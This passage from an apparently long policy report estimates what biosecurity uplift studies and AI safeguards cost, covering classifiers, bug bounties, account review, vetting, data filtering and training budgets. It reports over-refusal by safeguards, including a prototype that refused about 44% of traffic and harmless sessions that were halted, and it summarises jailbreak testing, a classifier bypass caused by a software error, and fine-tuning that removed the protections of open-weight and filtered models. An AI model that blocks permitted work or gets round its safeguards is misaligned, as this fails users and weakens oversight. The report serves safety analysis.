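Even a large trial of novices provides little information about other users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that researchers should report uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise, because a lone amateur and a well-equipped team have different needs. This requires a separate sample for each kind of user. Trained biologists would also be expensive. At an assumed $150 an hour, 156 hours of one biologist's time would cost $23,400 in wages alone, almost twice what Active Site spent in total on each novice.

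### What cheaper studies can show

An uplift study costs less if it leaves out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio in which novices worked through existing biology benchmarks on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had a technical background, did longer coding tasks, usually one each.

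AI raised the novices' accuracy a bit more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%.

The study's cost has to be estimated from its size. If everyone used the full time allowed, participants spent roughly 1,240 hours on the tasks, about a twentieth of the Active Site total. If participants earned $40 an hour and three researchers each spent six months on the study at $150,000 a year, it would have cost about $275,000. This excludes the cost of writing the benchmarks, which already existed.

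Large gains on written tasks in such a study may not carry over to the laboratory. Participants in the Active Site trial used many of the same models but did not complete significantly more laboratory work than those without them. It is also unclear how much the human participants add to the study. Models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. A developer could have learned much of this for far less money by running the benchmarks on the model alone. The participants mainly show whether ordinary people can get good answers from a model and get past its safeguards. In this study they mostly could, and about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

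Another option is to have people write plans for an attack and pay experts to grade them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this with the consultancy Nemesys Insights for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model the next day. The graders didn't know which group had written which plan.

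In all four areas, graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a meaningful improvement over a search engine only for radiological weapons. If Amazon had looked only at the quality of the model's answers, without comparison groups, it might have concluded that the model was dangerous in biology too, and paid for safeguards on that basis.

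A biology-only version with 50 people in each of the three groups would produce 200 plans over 200 person-days. Paying participants $30 an hour for eight hours a day would cost $48,000. If four experts each spent an hour on every plan at $150 an hour, grading would cost $120,000. Employing one researcher for six months would bring the total to about $240,000. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest grading would cost more than paying the participants. The study would test whether the model improves people's plans, but not whether anyone could carry them out.

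A developer can also keep the laboratory work and use fewer participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a three-day task. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Four of the five with ChatGPT finished within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour half the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

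A pilot like this might cost $150,000, mostly for staff to design the task and supervise the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is worth the money even without a statistically significant result, because watching people shows where AI helps and where it fails. Their early volunteers, for example, lost time when ChatGPT told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Such observations help a developer decide which answers its model should withhold, but a pilot with ten people is not much help in deciding whether the model is safe to release, because it can detect only a very large effect.

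Developers have nevertheless relied on small trials. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had samples of around 8 to 10 people, and that Anthropic's trials on acquiring bioweapons contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Acting on a worrying result from a small trial is sensible, because if the result is wrong, the developer has only added some unnecessary safeguards. A reassuring result is much less useful, because with ten people per group, a trial of the Active Site tasks would detect a true doubling from 6.6% less than 2% of the time. A rule that only told developers to run an uplift study would therefore reward them for buying the smallest one available.

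The UK government's £210,281 contract for a laboratory study gives a market price for something in between. The award notice is DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Stotles' *Human Uplift Studies*, a listing on a site that tracks public contracts, names Imperial College Projects as the supplier. The contract was for a short randomised trial in which people with varying levels of biology expertise carry out a biology task. The price was about $269,000 at the exchange rate in DSIT's Gryphon contract from the same year. That would pay for only 22 people at Active Site's cost per participant, though a shorter task would allow more.

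Participants in short online studies cost less. A separate £5 million DSIT contract covers about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people for four hours each, plus 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. The contract is not specific to biology and pays only for participants and a platform. Even if the uplift studies used all the money, each would cost about £250,000, or £1,250 per person. Four hours is too short to learn to keep cells alive, so this price is a guide only for written tasks.

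| Study | People | Time per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 | Up to 156 hours | $1.9 million (stated) |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 | Up to 13 hours per task | About $275,000 (estimate) |
| UK laboratory study | Unknown | Unknown | About $269,000 (contract price) |
| Written plans, biology only | 150 (assumed) | One or two days | About $240,000 (estimate) |
| Los Alamos | 10 | Three days per attempt | About $150,000 (estimate) |

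### Sharing a trial

METR proposes running perhaps two large trials a year and testing several models together. It suggests that AI companies could jointly fund the trials. Active Site was already funded partly this way, since one of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum.

Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay $380,000 a year, compared with $1.9 million for a firm that commissions a single trial alone. Equal shares would still be harder for small firms to afford. If the four largest developers paid 80% of the total, the other six would each pay about $127,000 a year.

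METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if the organisers add it to the list of models that participants can use, as Active Site did. But participants can then switch between models, so the trial measures the effect of having access to all of them. A developer that wants to measure the effect of its own model needs a separate group of participants who use only that model.

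Sharing a trial saves developers much less if each model needs a separate group of participants. A trial with ten model groups and one internet-only group, each with 76 people, would require 836 participants. By the same arithmetic as before, it would cost between $6.1 million and $10.4 million, depending on how much of the original cost was fixed. Two such trials a year would cost each developer $1.2 million to $2.1 million, and the groups would still be too small to detect a doubling.

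A small developer may not need its own study, however. If a large trial finds that the best models give novices little help, a weaker model probably gives them little help too. The developer could then cite the published result without paying anything, which makes it harder to persuade developers to help fund a trial. The argument fails if the developer's model is unusually good at biology, for instance because the developer trained it on laboratory protocols. It also fails if the trial finds a large effect, because the developer can't tell whether its own model would have the same effect.

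Uplift studies are also slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last four days, so the results provide very little evidence about either model. If trials ran twice a year, results for a model that just missed one would take about 14 months: six until the next trial, two for the laboratory work, and six for the analysis at Active Site's pace. METR mentions that a trial could instead run continuously, recruiting new people as new models appear. This would shorten the wait, but the organisers would still need enough people on each model to learn anything about it.

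METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, and only where the risk in the meantime is tolerable. That excludes open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A firm that plans to publish its weights would have to hold the model back until a trial was over, possibly for longer than the model stays competitive. It would be cheaper to look for a finished trial of a closed model that scores at least as well as the firm's own on the same biology benchmarks. If that trial was large enough and found little uplift, it is fair evidence that the open-weight model would provide no more, at least until somebody fine-tunes it.

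## What do safeguards cost to build and run?

A small company that hosts its own model would probably spend roughly $180,000 to $1.7 million on biological safeguards in the first year, mostly on staff. The best published figures are for the extra computing that a classifier needs, which at Anthropic fell from 23.7% of the cost of answering queries to about 1% within a year. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, which takes little computing, but they can't screen anything after release.

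### How a classifier screens queries

The classifiers that guard chatbots are usually small language models trained to recognise one kind of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about which topics to permit and which to block. Another model then writes examples of permitted and blocked questions and answers, translates and rewords them, and rewrites some as jailbreak attempts. Anthropic trains the classifier on these examples.

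In the 2025 system, one classifier checked each prompt and a second checked the answer token by token as the model produced it, stopping the answer if it turned harmful. Both had to check every conversation, including the great majority that had nothing to do with weapons, so the cost grows with use. Doubling the number of queries doubles the amount of text to check.

A developer could avoid the expense of classifiers by relying on refusal training alone, but it would get much less protection. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model with only refusal training blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 95% when classifiers were added.

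### What Anthropic has published

The 2025 classifiers raised the cost of inference (running the model to answer queries) by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That version covered only chemical weapons. With broader rules that included biology, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

An earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. Outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking this prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on every question. The evidence that the later, more usable version was also secure came mostly from automated tests.

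In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.

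Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%, an 87% drop from 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the new system with an updated version of the old one:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
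| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing looks real. If the old design added 23.7% to computing, 3.5% of that is 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals. The updated version of the old system already refused only 0.073% of queries, and the probe and second classifier cut that rate by about a third. The rest of the fall presumably came from better training data and settings.

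A low overall rate of mistaken refusals can also hide a high rate in one field. If 1% of a service's queries are about biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the service mistakenly refuses one biology query in 20.

### What a smaller service would pay

A small developer can't assume that it would match Anthropic's 1%, because the percentage depends on how large the classifier is compared with the model it guards. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads all traffic would add about 15% to the computing of a 27-billion-parameter model, but 50% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. If a probe screens the traffic first and passes only 5.5% of it to the classifier, these figures drop to 0.8% and 2.8%. A company that sells to biologists would need more computing, because its probe would pass on more traffic. To use a probe, a developer also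 needs access to the model's internal calculations, which it doesn't have if it rents the model from someone else.

The yearly cost of screening is:

annual inference bill × percentage overhead

The table applies this to two imaginary services. The 5% column represents a company that has copied the published design but not perfected it.

| Service | Annual inference bill | At 23.7% | At 5% | At 1% |
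|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $500,000 | $118,500 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Large | $1 billion | $237 million | $50 million | $10 million |

Cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves the large service $227 million a year, so it can afford a team to work on efficiency. The small service saves $113,500, which pays for about half an engineer. If the improvement took $500,000 of engineering, it would pay for itself within a year only for companies with annual inference bills above $2.2 million. A small company may therefore reasonably keep the less efficient version and pay a higher percentage than its large competitors. Anthropic has narrowed this gap by publishing the design, so small companies don't have to repeat the research.

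### Building the classifier and attacking it

No developer publishes what it spends on engineering for these systems. METR guessed that a team needs months. Cunningham and colleagues list nearly 30 authors and credit about a dozen with work on infrastructure, but a company that copies a published design for one model should need far fewer people. At $200,000 a year per engineer, two engineers for three months would cost $100,000, and six engineers for nine months would cost $900,000.

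The company then has to test whether the classifier works. Anthropic did this with a bug bounty, inviting 405 people and offering up to $15,000 per jailbreak. About 183 of them participated seriously. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. That is about $20 an hour, because most attempts earned nothing. One apparent success turned out to be a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A company that tested only the classifier, rather than the complete service, would have missed this.

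Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the newer system. The same effort would cost about $35,000 at $20 an hour, or $174,000 at $100 an hour. A little-known company would probably pay closer to the higher figure, because skilled attackers gain less reputation from beating its safeguards.

A crude classifier takes much less work to build than a precise one. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with a classifier that redirected almost all biology queries to a weaker model. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of redirected biology queries by about 85%. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

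A small company could make the same choice and launch with a filter that blocks nearly all biology. This may be good enough permanently for a company that sells a coding assistant, but a company whose customers are mostly biologists has to pay for the precise version before it can sell anything.

### People who review accounts

A classifier can block an answer, but someone still has to decide whether the user is dangerous. The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind has a team that reviews and investigates suspicious activity. Neither Google DeepMind nor its competitors publish what this work costs.

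Reviewing suspicious use is difficult because legitimate and dangerous research can look the same. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic investigated. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for risky work on a virus. After the model refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A reviewer has to understand the science, look into the institution and connect activity across accounts, which a general content moderator would struggle to do.

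The refusal rate gives a rough estimate of how much work it would take to review blocked queries. If each query costs one cent, the small service's $500,000 pays for 50 million queries a year, and a refusal rate of 0.05% produces 25,000 blocked queries. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 4,200 hours and cost about $420,000 at $100 an hour. If software sorted the cases first and the specialist examined one in 20, the specialist's time would cost about $21,000.

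Either way, review costs several times as much as the $5,000 of computing in the 1% case. False alarms add to that cost by taking up reviewers' time, and they also annoy customers. At the older classifier's 1.74% rate, the same company would block 870,000 queries a year, far too many for people to check.

Anthropic is moving some of this work to its customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system for businesses in which customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This lowers the developer's costs, but probably suits only customers large enough to have security staff. Anthropic also developed the system with more than 100 customers, which would be very hard for a small company to do.

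### Vetting biologists

OpenAI vets organisations that want to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, and a member of staff reviews each submission, according to its *Request access* page. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another tier, for OpenAI's ordinary models, which requires applicants to give details of their organisation and intended use. American university laboratories have their own route to GPT-Rosalind, with separate verification, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

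Anthropic worked with the US government to set up its programme for life scientists. The company's newest model for biology and cybersecurity is open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

None of these pages lists a cost. If checking an application takes two to five hours at $100 an hour, 100 applications a year would cost $20,000 to $50,000. Vetting whole organisations is cheaper per user, because one approval can cover hundreds of employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies can "piggyback" on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous materials. That helps a developer whose customers are pharmaceutical companies, but a small developer may have more customers at start-ups and small laboratories, where it can rely less on existing protocols and must do more of the checking itself.

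### Lost customers

There is little evidence on lost customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes queries between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept intervening, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). He didn't give a number, and many of the interventions concerned cybersecurity. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that harmless requests also set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

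The loss depends mostly on who the customers are:

lost revenue = annual revenue × share from biology users × share of them who leave

A general-purpose company that earns 3% of its $2 million revenue from biology users loses $15,000 if a quarter of those users leave. The loss is $400,000 if biology users provide 80% of the revenue.

Anthropic can absorb such losses more easily than most small companies because it has a second model to answer blocked queries and other products to sell while it improves the classifier. Even so, it acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

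### A first-year estimate for a small hosted service

The next table combines these figures for the service with a $500,000 inference bill. Every row is an estimate based on the assumptions above. The table leaves out lost revenue and the cost of testing the underlying model.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classifier | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Paying people to attack it | $35,000 | $175,000 |
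| Extra computing | $5,000 | $120,000 |
| Reviewing flagged activity | $20,000 | $420,000 |
| Vetting biologists | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| First-year total | $180,000 | $1,665,000 |

In the low case, a company copies a published design, accepts a fairly crude filter and has software do most of the sorting. In the high case, it builds its own system and has people check everything the classifier blocks. Later years would cost less because most of the building would be done, but the company would still have to retrain the classifier as attackers find new methods and its own models change.

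A company that blocks all biology could spend less than the low case, because it wouldn't need to vet anyone and could use a simpler classifier.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on safeguards inside the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but RAND, a US think tank, found that removing such safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Refusal training therefore protects mainly against people who don't try to get around it.

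A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter, a list of suspicious terms, removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. A milder filter used ModernBERT, a small language model, to judge documents.

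These sizes allow an estimate of the computing. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. If a filter model with 400 million parameters read all the data, its share of the training computation would be:

(2 × 0.4 billion) / (6 × 6.9 billion) ≈ 1.9%

If the filter read only the 8.42% of documents that the list of terms caught, its share would be about 0.16%. Training a model of this size once on rented chips might cost $40,000, so filtering would add less than $1,000. The percentage falls as the trained model gets larger, because the filter can stay the same size.

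The larger costs are harder to measure. Experts have to decide what to remove, and a developer that finds a mistake after training may have to train the model again. A filter that removes one document in 12 must also remove a lot of harmless text, which could make the model worse at ordinary biology. This matters more to a company that sells to biologists than to one that sells a coding assistant.

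The most tamper-resistant model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained using the strict filter and two further methods meant to suppress harmful answers. The paper describes the model's resistance as state of the art. A developer that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't use this approach, because the original developer has already chosen the training data. Such a developer's cheapest option is to start from a filtered model, if a good enough one exists.

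### Academic biological tools

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) gives two examples of filtering training data. The developers of Evo, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left potentially worrying proteins out of the training data for its open version. Neither model lost much general ability, while the open version of ESM3 became much worse at predicting how well viruses would thrive.

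Shortly after Evo's release, someone undid the protection from data filtering by fine-tuning the model on the kind of viral genomes its developers had left out. Rivera concludes that filtering works only if the developer also controls access to the finished model. *Deep Ignorance* is more optimistic, but it deals with language models. How long filtering remains effective probably depends on how easily an outsider can find the missing data, and Rivera notes that many leading biological tools are trained on public databases.

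Managed access is the step academic groups can't afford, according to Rivera, who wrote the report for EBRC, a consortium of engineering biology researchers. It means people use a tool through the developer's servers and never receive the weights. The group has to pay for the servers, build and maintain the software, and decide which applicants to trust. Rivera thinks the servers alone would be too expensive for most groups, which would also be unlikely to get extra money or staff for the rest.

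Rivera doesn't estimate this cost. Renting one suitable chip all year at $2.50 an hour costs about $22,000, so a tool that needs two to eight chips would cost $44,000 to $175,000. Half an engineer's time would add $100,000, and vetting 100 users at the rates above would add another $20,000 to $50,000. The total is roughly $165,000 to $325,000 a year for as long as people use the tool. A company could cover this by charging its users, but that would be difficult for an academic group that wants other scientists to adopt its tool.

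Managed access also limits other researchers, who can't fine-tune a model or build it into their own software without the weights. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, it withheld the code and limited users to ten submissions a day. Other scientists complained that they couldn't evaluate the model properly and might have to spend time recreating it. Rivera considers managed access disproportionate for today's tools, partly because experts haven't agreed on which abilities would be dangerous. He would have national laboratories host any future tool that did need it.

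### Does cost explain why safeguards differ?

Developers' safeguards vary widely. SecureBio ran its BioTIER prompts on 52 models from ten developers. The models refused from under 10% to almost all of the dangerous or restricted prompts, and no open-weight model refused as many as half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and every model answered at least 75% of them.

This pattern could reflect how much money developers have or how much risk their models pose. The strongest safeguards belong to a few highly capable models that developers keep on their own servers, and those developers have the most reason to worry about misuse. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small, and a model that knows little biology needs less protection.

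Differences between the richest companies seem to depend more on what they choose to block than on what they can afford. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing the benchmark, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, without any loss on harmless questions, because Google had added a filter to its service. Google could surely have afforded this filter earlier. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell over the same period, probably not for lack of money either.

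The main obstacle to safeguarding open-weight models is how developers release them. A service-level filter like Google's is separate from the weights, so it can't protect downloaded copies, however much a developer spends on it. Developers could still train these models to refuse more often. BioTIER doesn't yet test jailbreaks, so a model can score well just by refusing direct questions, and training it to do that costs far less than the full system in the table above. A low score is therefore more likely to be due to a developer's priorities or lack of biological expertise than to the price of a classifier.

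Expertise could be a barrier for a small company. SecureBio needed 15 specialists with doctorate-level knowledge to write 542 prompts and agree on how to classify each one. The questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics, and an engineer without a biology background would also have trouble judging them. A small company can ask SecureBio for access to the prompts to find out where its model goes wrong, but it still needs someone who can set the rules.

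Cost probably matters more for resistance to determined attackers, which BioTIER leaves out, because that requires classifiers, people paid to try to break the safeguards, and people to review accounts. A small company might also doubt that this spending would improve safety much. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so someone a small service turns away could often download a comparable model. This weakens the case for expensive safeguards on a model that is no better at biology than the free alternatives, but not on one that is unusually good at biology, since a user turned away from it may not find a comparable model elsewhere.

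## How large are these costs beside a training budget?

A developer that spends $5 million on its final training run would pay about 2% of that sum for existing benchmarks and a short expert review, or about 10% for a full red-teaming contract. If it also commissioned its own laboratory trial and wrote a new benchmark, the total would be 56% to 106% of the run's cost. A developer with a $500 million run would pay about 1% or less for the same work. These percentages overstate the burden because the final run is usually a small part of a developer's spending.

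### What models cost to train

Most published training costs cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. People usually calculate these costs by multiplying hours of chip use by a rental price.

The newest training cost estimate for a leading closed model is $490 million, for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, and is based on 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. A second method, which adds up electricity and wear on the chips, gave the same result. But both methods use the same number of hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

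Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the computing between training and research, so we can't tell from the filing how much one model cost to train. Its spending is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. A $500 million budget is a fair guide to a large training run in 2025, but some newer runs may have cost much more.

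Arcee AI, an American start-up, is a useful example of a mid-size developer because it has published the full cost of developing its models. It spent $20 million over six months on four models, the last of them the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. Arcee's account, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, says this includes salaries, data and storage as well as computing. VentureBeat gives $20 million as the cost of a single 33-day run, which is probably a mistake. The run used 2,048 chips for a total of about 1.6 million chip-hours, so Arcee would have paid more than $12 per chip-hour. At an assumed rate of $5, the run cost about $8 million.

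DeepSeek is the best-known example of cheap training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. That model is nearly two years old, but its cost allows a rough estimate for its successors. Training computation grows with the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and learned from 33 trillion, according to The Decoder:

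(49 × 33) / (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3

V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million to train at V3's prices and efficiency. The same method gives about $4 million for the smaller V4-Flash, which is less than V3 cost.

Both estimates are probably too low because developers now spend far more on post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a paper on how governments can obtain language models, reports that one stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) cost $530,000 for M1, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. 虎嗅网's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's two reinforcement-learning runs for its MiMo-V2.6 models together cost about $31,000 an hour. A day at that rate costs about $744,000, more than the high estimate for a red-teaming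 exercise.

Some final training runs are cheaper than DeepSeek's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Ai2. It also lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI is a large developer, so a cheap final run doesn't show that the developer is small.

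Fine-tuning can cost almost nothing by comparison. The SEA-LION project adapts American open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages. Its 70-billion-parameter version took 63,360 H100-hours and 12,800 H200-hours, which comes to about $160,000 at $2 an hour for the H100s and an assumed $2.50 for the H200s. For a 9-billion-parameter version, the same paper lists 1,350 hours on eight chips. If that is the total across all eight, the cost was $2,700, which looks too low for the 200 billion tokens the model processed. If each chip ran for 1,350 hours, the cost was closer to $22,000.

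| Model | What the figure covers | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Final run | $490 million | Outside estimate |
| Arcee's four models | All costs over six months | $20 million | Stated cost |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Final run | About $16 million | Arithmetic from V3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Final run | $5.6 million | Stated cost, at an assumed chip price |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | Final run | $2.75 million | Outside estimate |
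| SEA-LION (70B) | Fine-tuning | About $160,000 | Arithmetic from chip-hours |
| SEA-LION (9B) | Fine-tuning | $2,700 to $22,000 | Arithmetic from chip-hours |

### Why the final run understates spending

Before a final training run, developers try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train some models they never release. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the model's $5.576 million training cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

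For this reason, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the models just before Olmo 3.1, gives elapsed training time instead of a single dollar figure. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the team ran four versions side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $74,000, almost the same as the low estimate for expert red-teaming.

Three companies have revealed enough about their spending for outsiders to estimate the gap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of their final runs with everything they spent on computing for research and development:

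| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

By these estimates, the developers spent four to ten times as much on all R&D computing as on the final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI, so the gap isn't limited to the largest developers.

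These shares are rough. Denain and Wu took MiniMax's and Z.ai's total spending from documents the companies published before listing in Hong Kong, but had to estimate the cost of the final runs from each model's size, the chips' efficiency and their hourly price. Their estimate for one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%.

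The figures for OpenAI are even less certain. They come from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest run of the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even so, final runs would make up most of the R&D computing only if they cost more than two times the estimate at MiniMax, more than four times at Z.ai or more than five times at OpenAI.

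A developer's total spending can also rise when its final training run gets cheaper. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop overall, since OpenAI expected its spending on R&D computing to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Comparing testing costs with the final run alone would make them look harder for OpenAI to afford, even though it expected to spend more on research.

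Developers also have large expenses besides computing. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million on R&D computing, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of the year, including $183 million on R&D computing. The rest went on staff, serving customers and other expenses. If final training runs took the share of R&D computing that Denain and Wu estimate, they made up roughly 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

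A small developer might need fewer experiments because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, as Denain and Wu point out, but Z.ai's doesn't. Arcee fits it better than either. Its engineers chose some methods partly because they had worked for another laboratory, and they trained a smaller model first to reduce the risk that the large one would fail. If the final run cost $8 million, it took about 40% of Arcee's $20 million total, so total costs for a developer like that are only about 2.5 times the cost of the final run.

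### Three packages of tests

Biosecurity's share of this spending depends on what the developer buys. The three packages below cover only testing and use prices from earlier sections.

The basic package consists of running existing benchmarks and paying a few experts to review the answers that look worrying. Its assumed cost is about $100,000, which is reasonable because running the benchmarks costs less than $20,000 and the low estimate for an expert exercise was $75,000.

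The middle package replaces the short review with a full red-teaming contract of about $0.5 million, roughly what the British government paid Gryphon Scientific for 12 weeks' work. The benchmarks cost so little that the total still rounds to $0.5 million.

The extended package also includes a dedicated uplift trial at $1.9 million and a new benchmark at $0.4 million to $2.9 million, for a total of $2.8 million to $5.3 million. Few small developers would buy all of this. The upper figure is also on the high side, because the $2.9 million probably paid for two years of benchmark writing rather than one test. The package is useful mainly as an upper limit on what a developer would spend if it had to produce all its own evidence.

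### The burden at different budgets

Dividing each package by four training budgets gives the burden ratios. The budget here is the cost of the final run.

| Package | Cost | $1 million | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.1 million | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Middle | $0.5 million | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Extended | $2.8–5.3 million | 280–530% | 56–106% | 5.6–10.6% | 0.6–1.1% |

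The basic package costs less than 1% of the training budget once that budget exceeds $10 million. The threshold is $50 million for the middle package and $280 million to $530 million for the extended one. The 1% line is arbitrary, but a cost that small would be hard to notice among ordinary changes in the price of computing. For Grok 4, Epoch AI allowed for a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, a difference of about 15%.

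DeepSeek-V3's training run cost a little more than $5 million. The middle package would have added 9% to that cost, and the extended package 50% to 95%. For Grok 4, the middle package comes to 0.1% of the training cost, close to Wilson's estimate of 0.12% for Google's Gemini.

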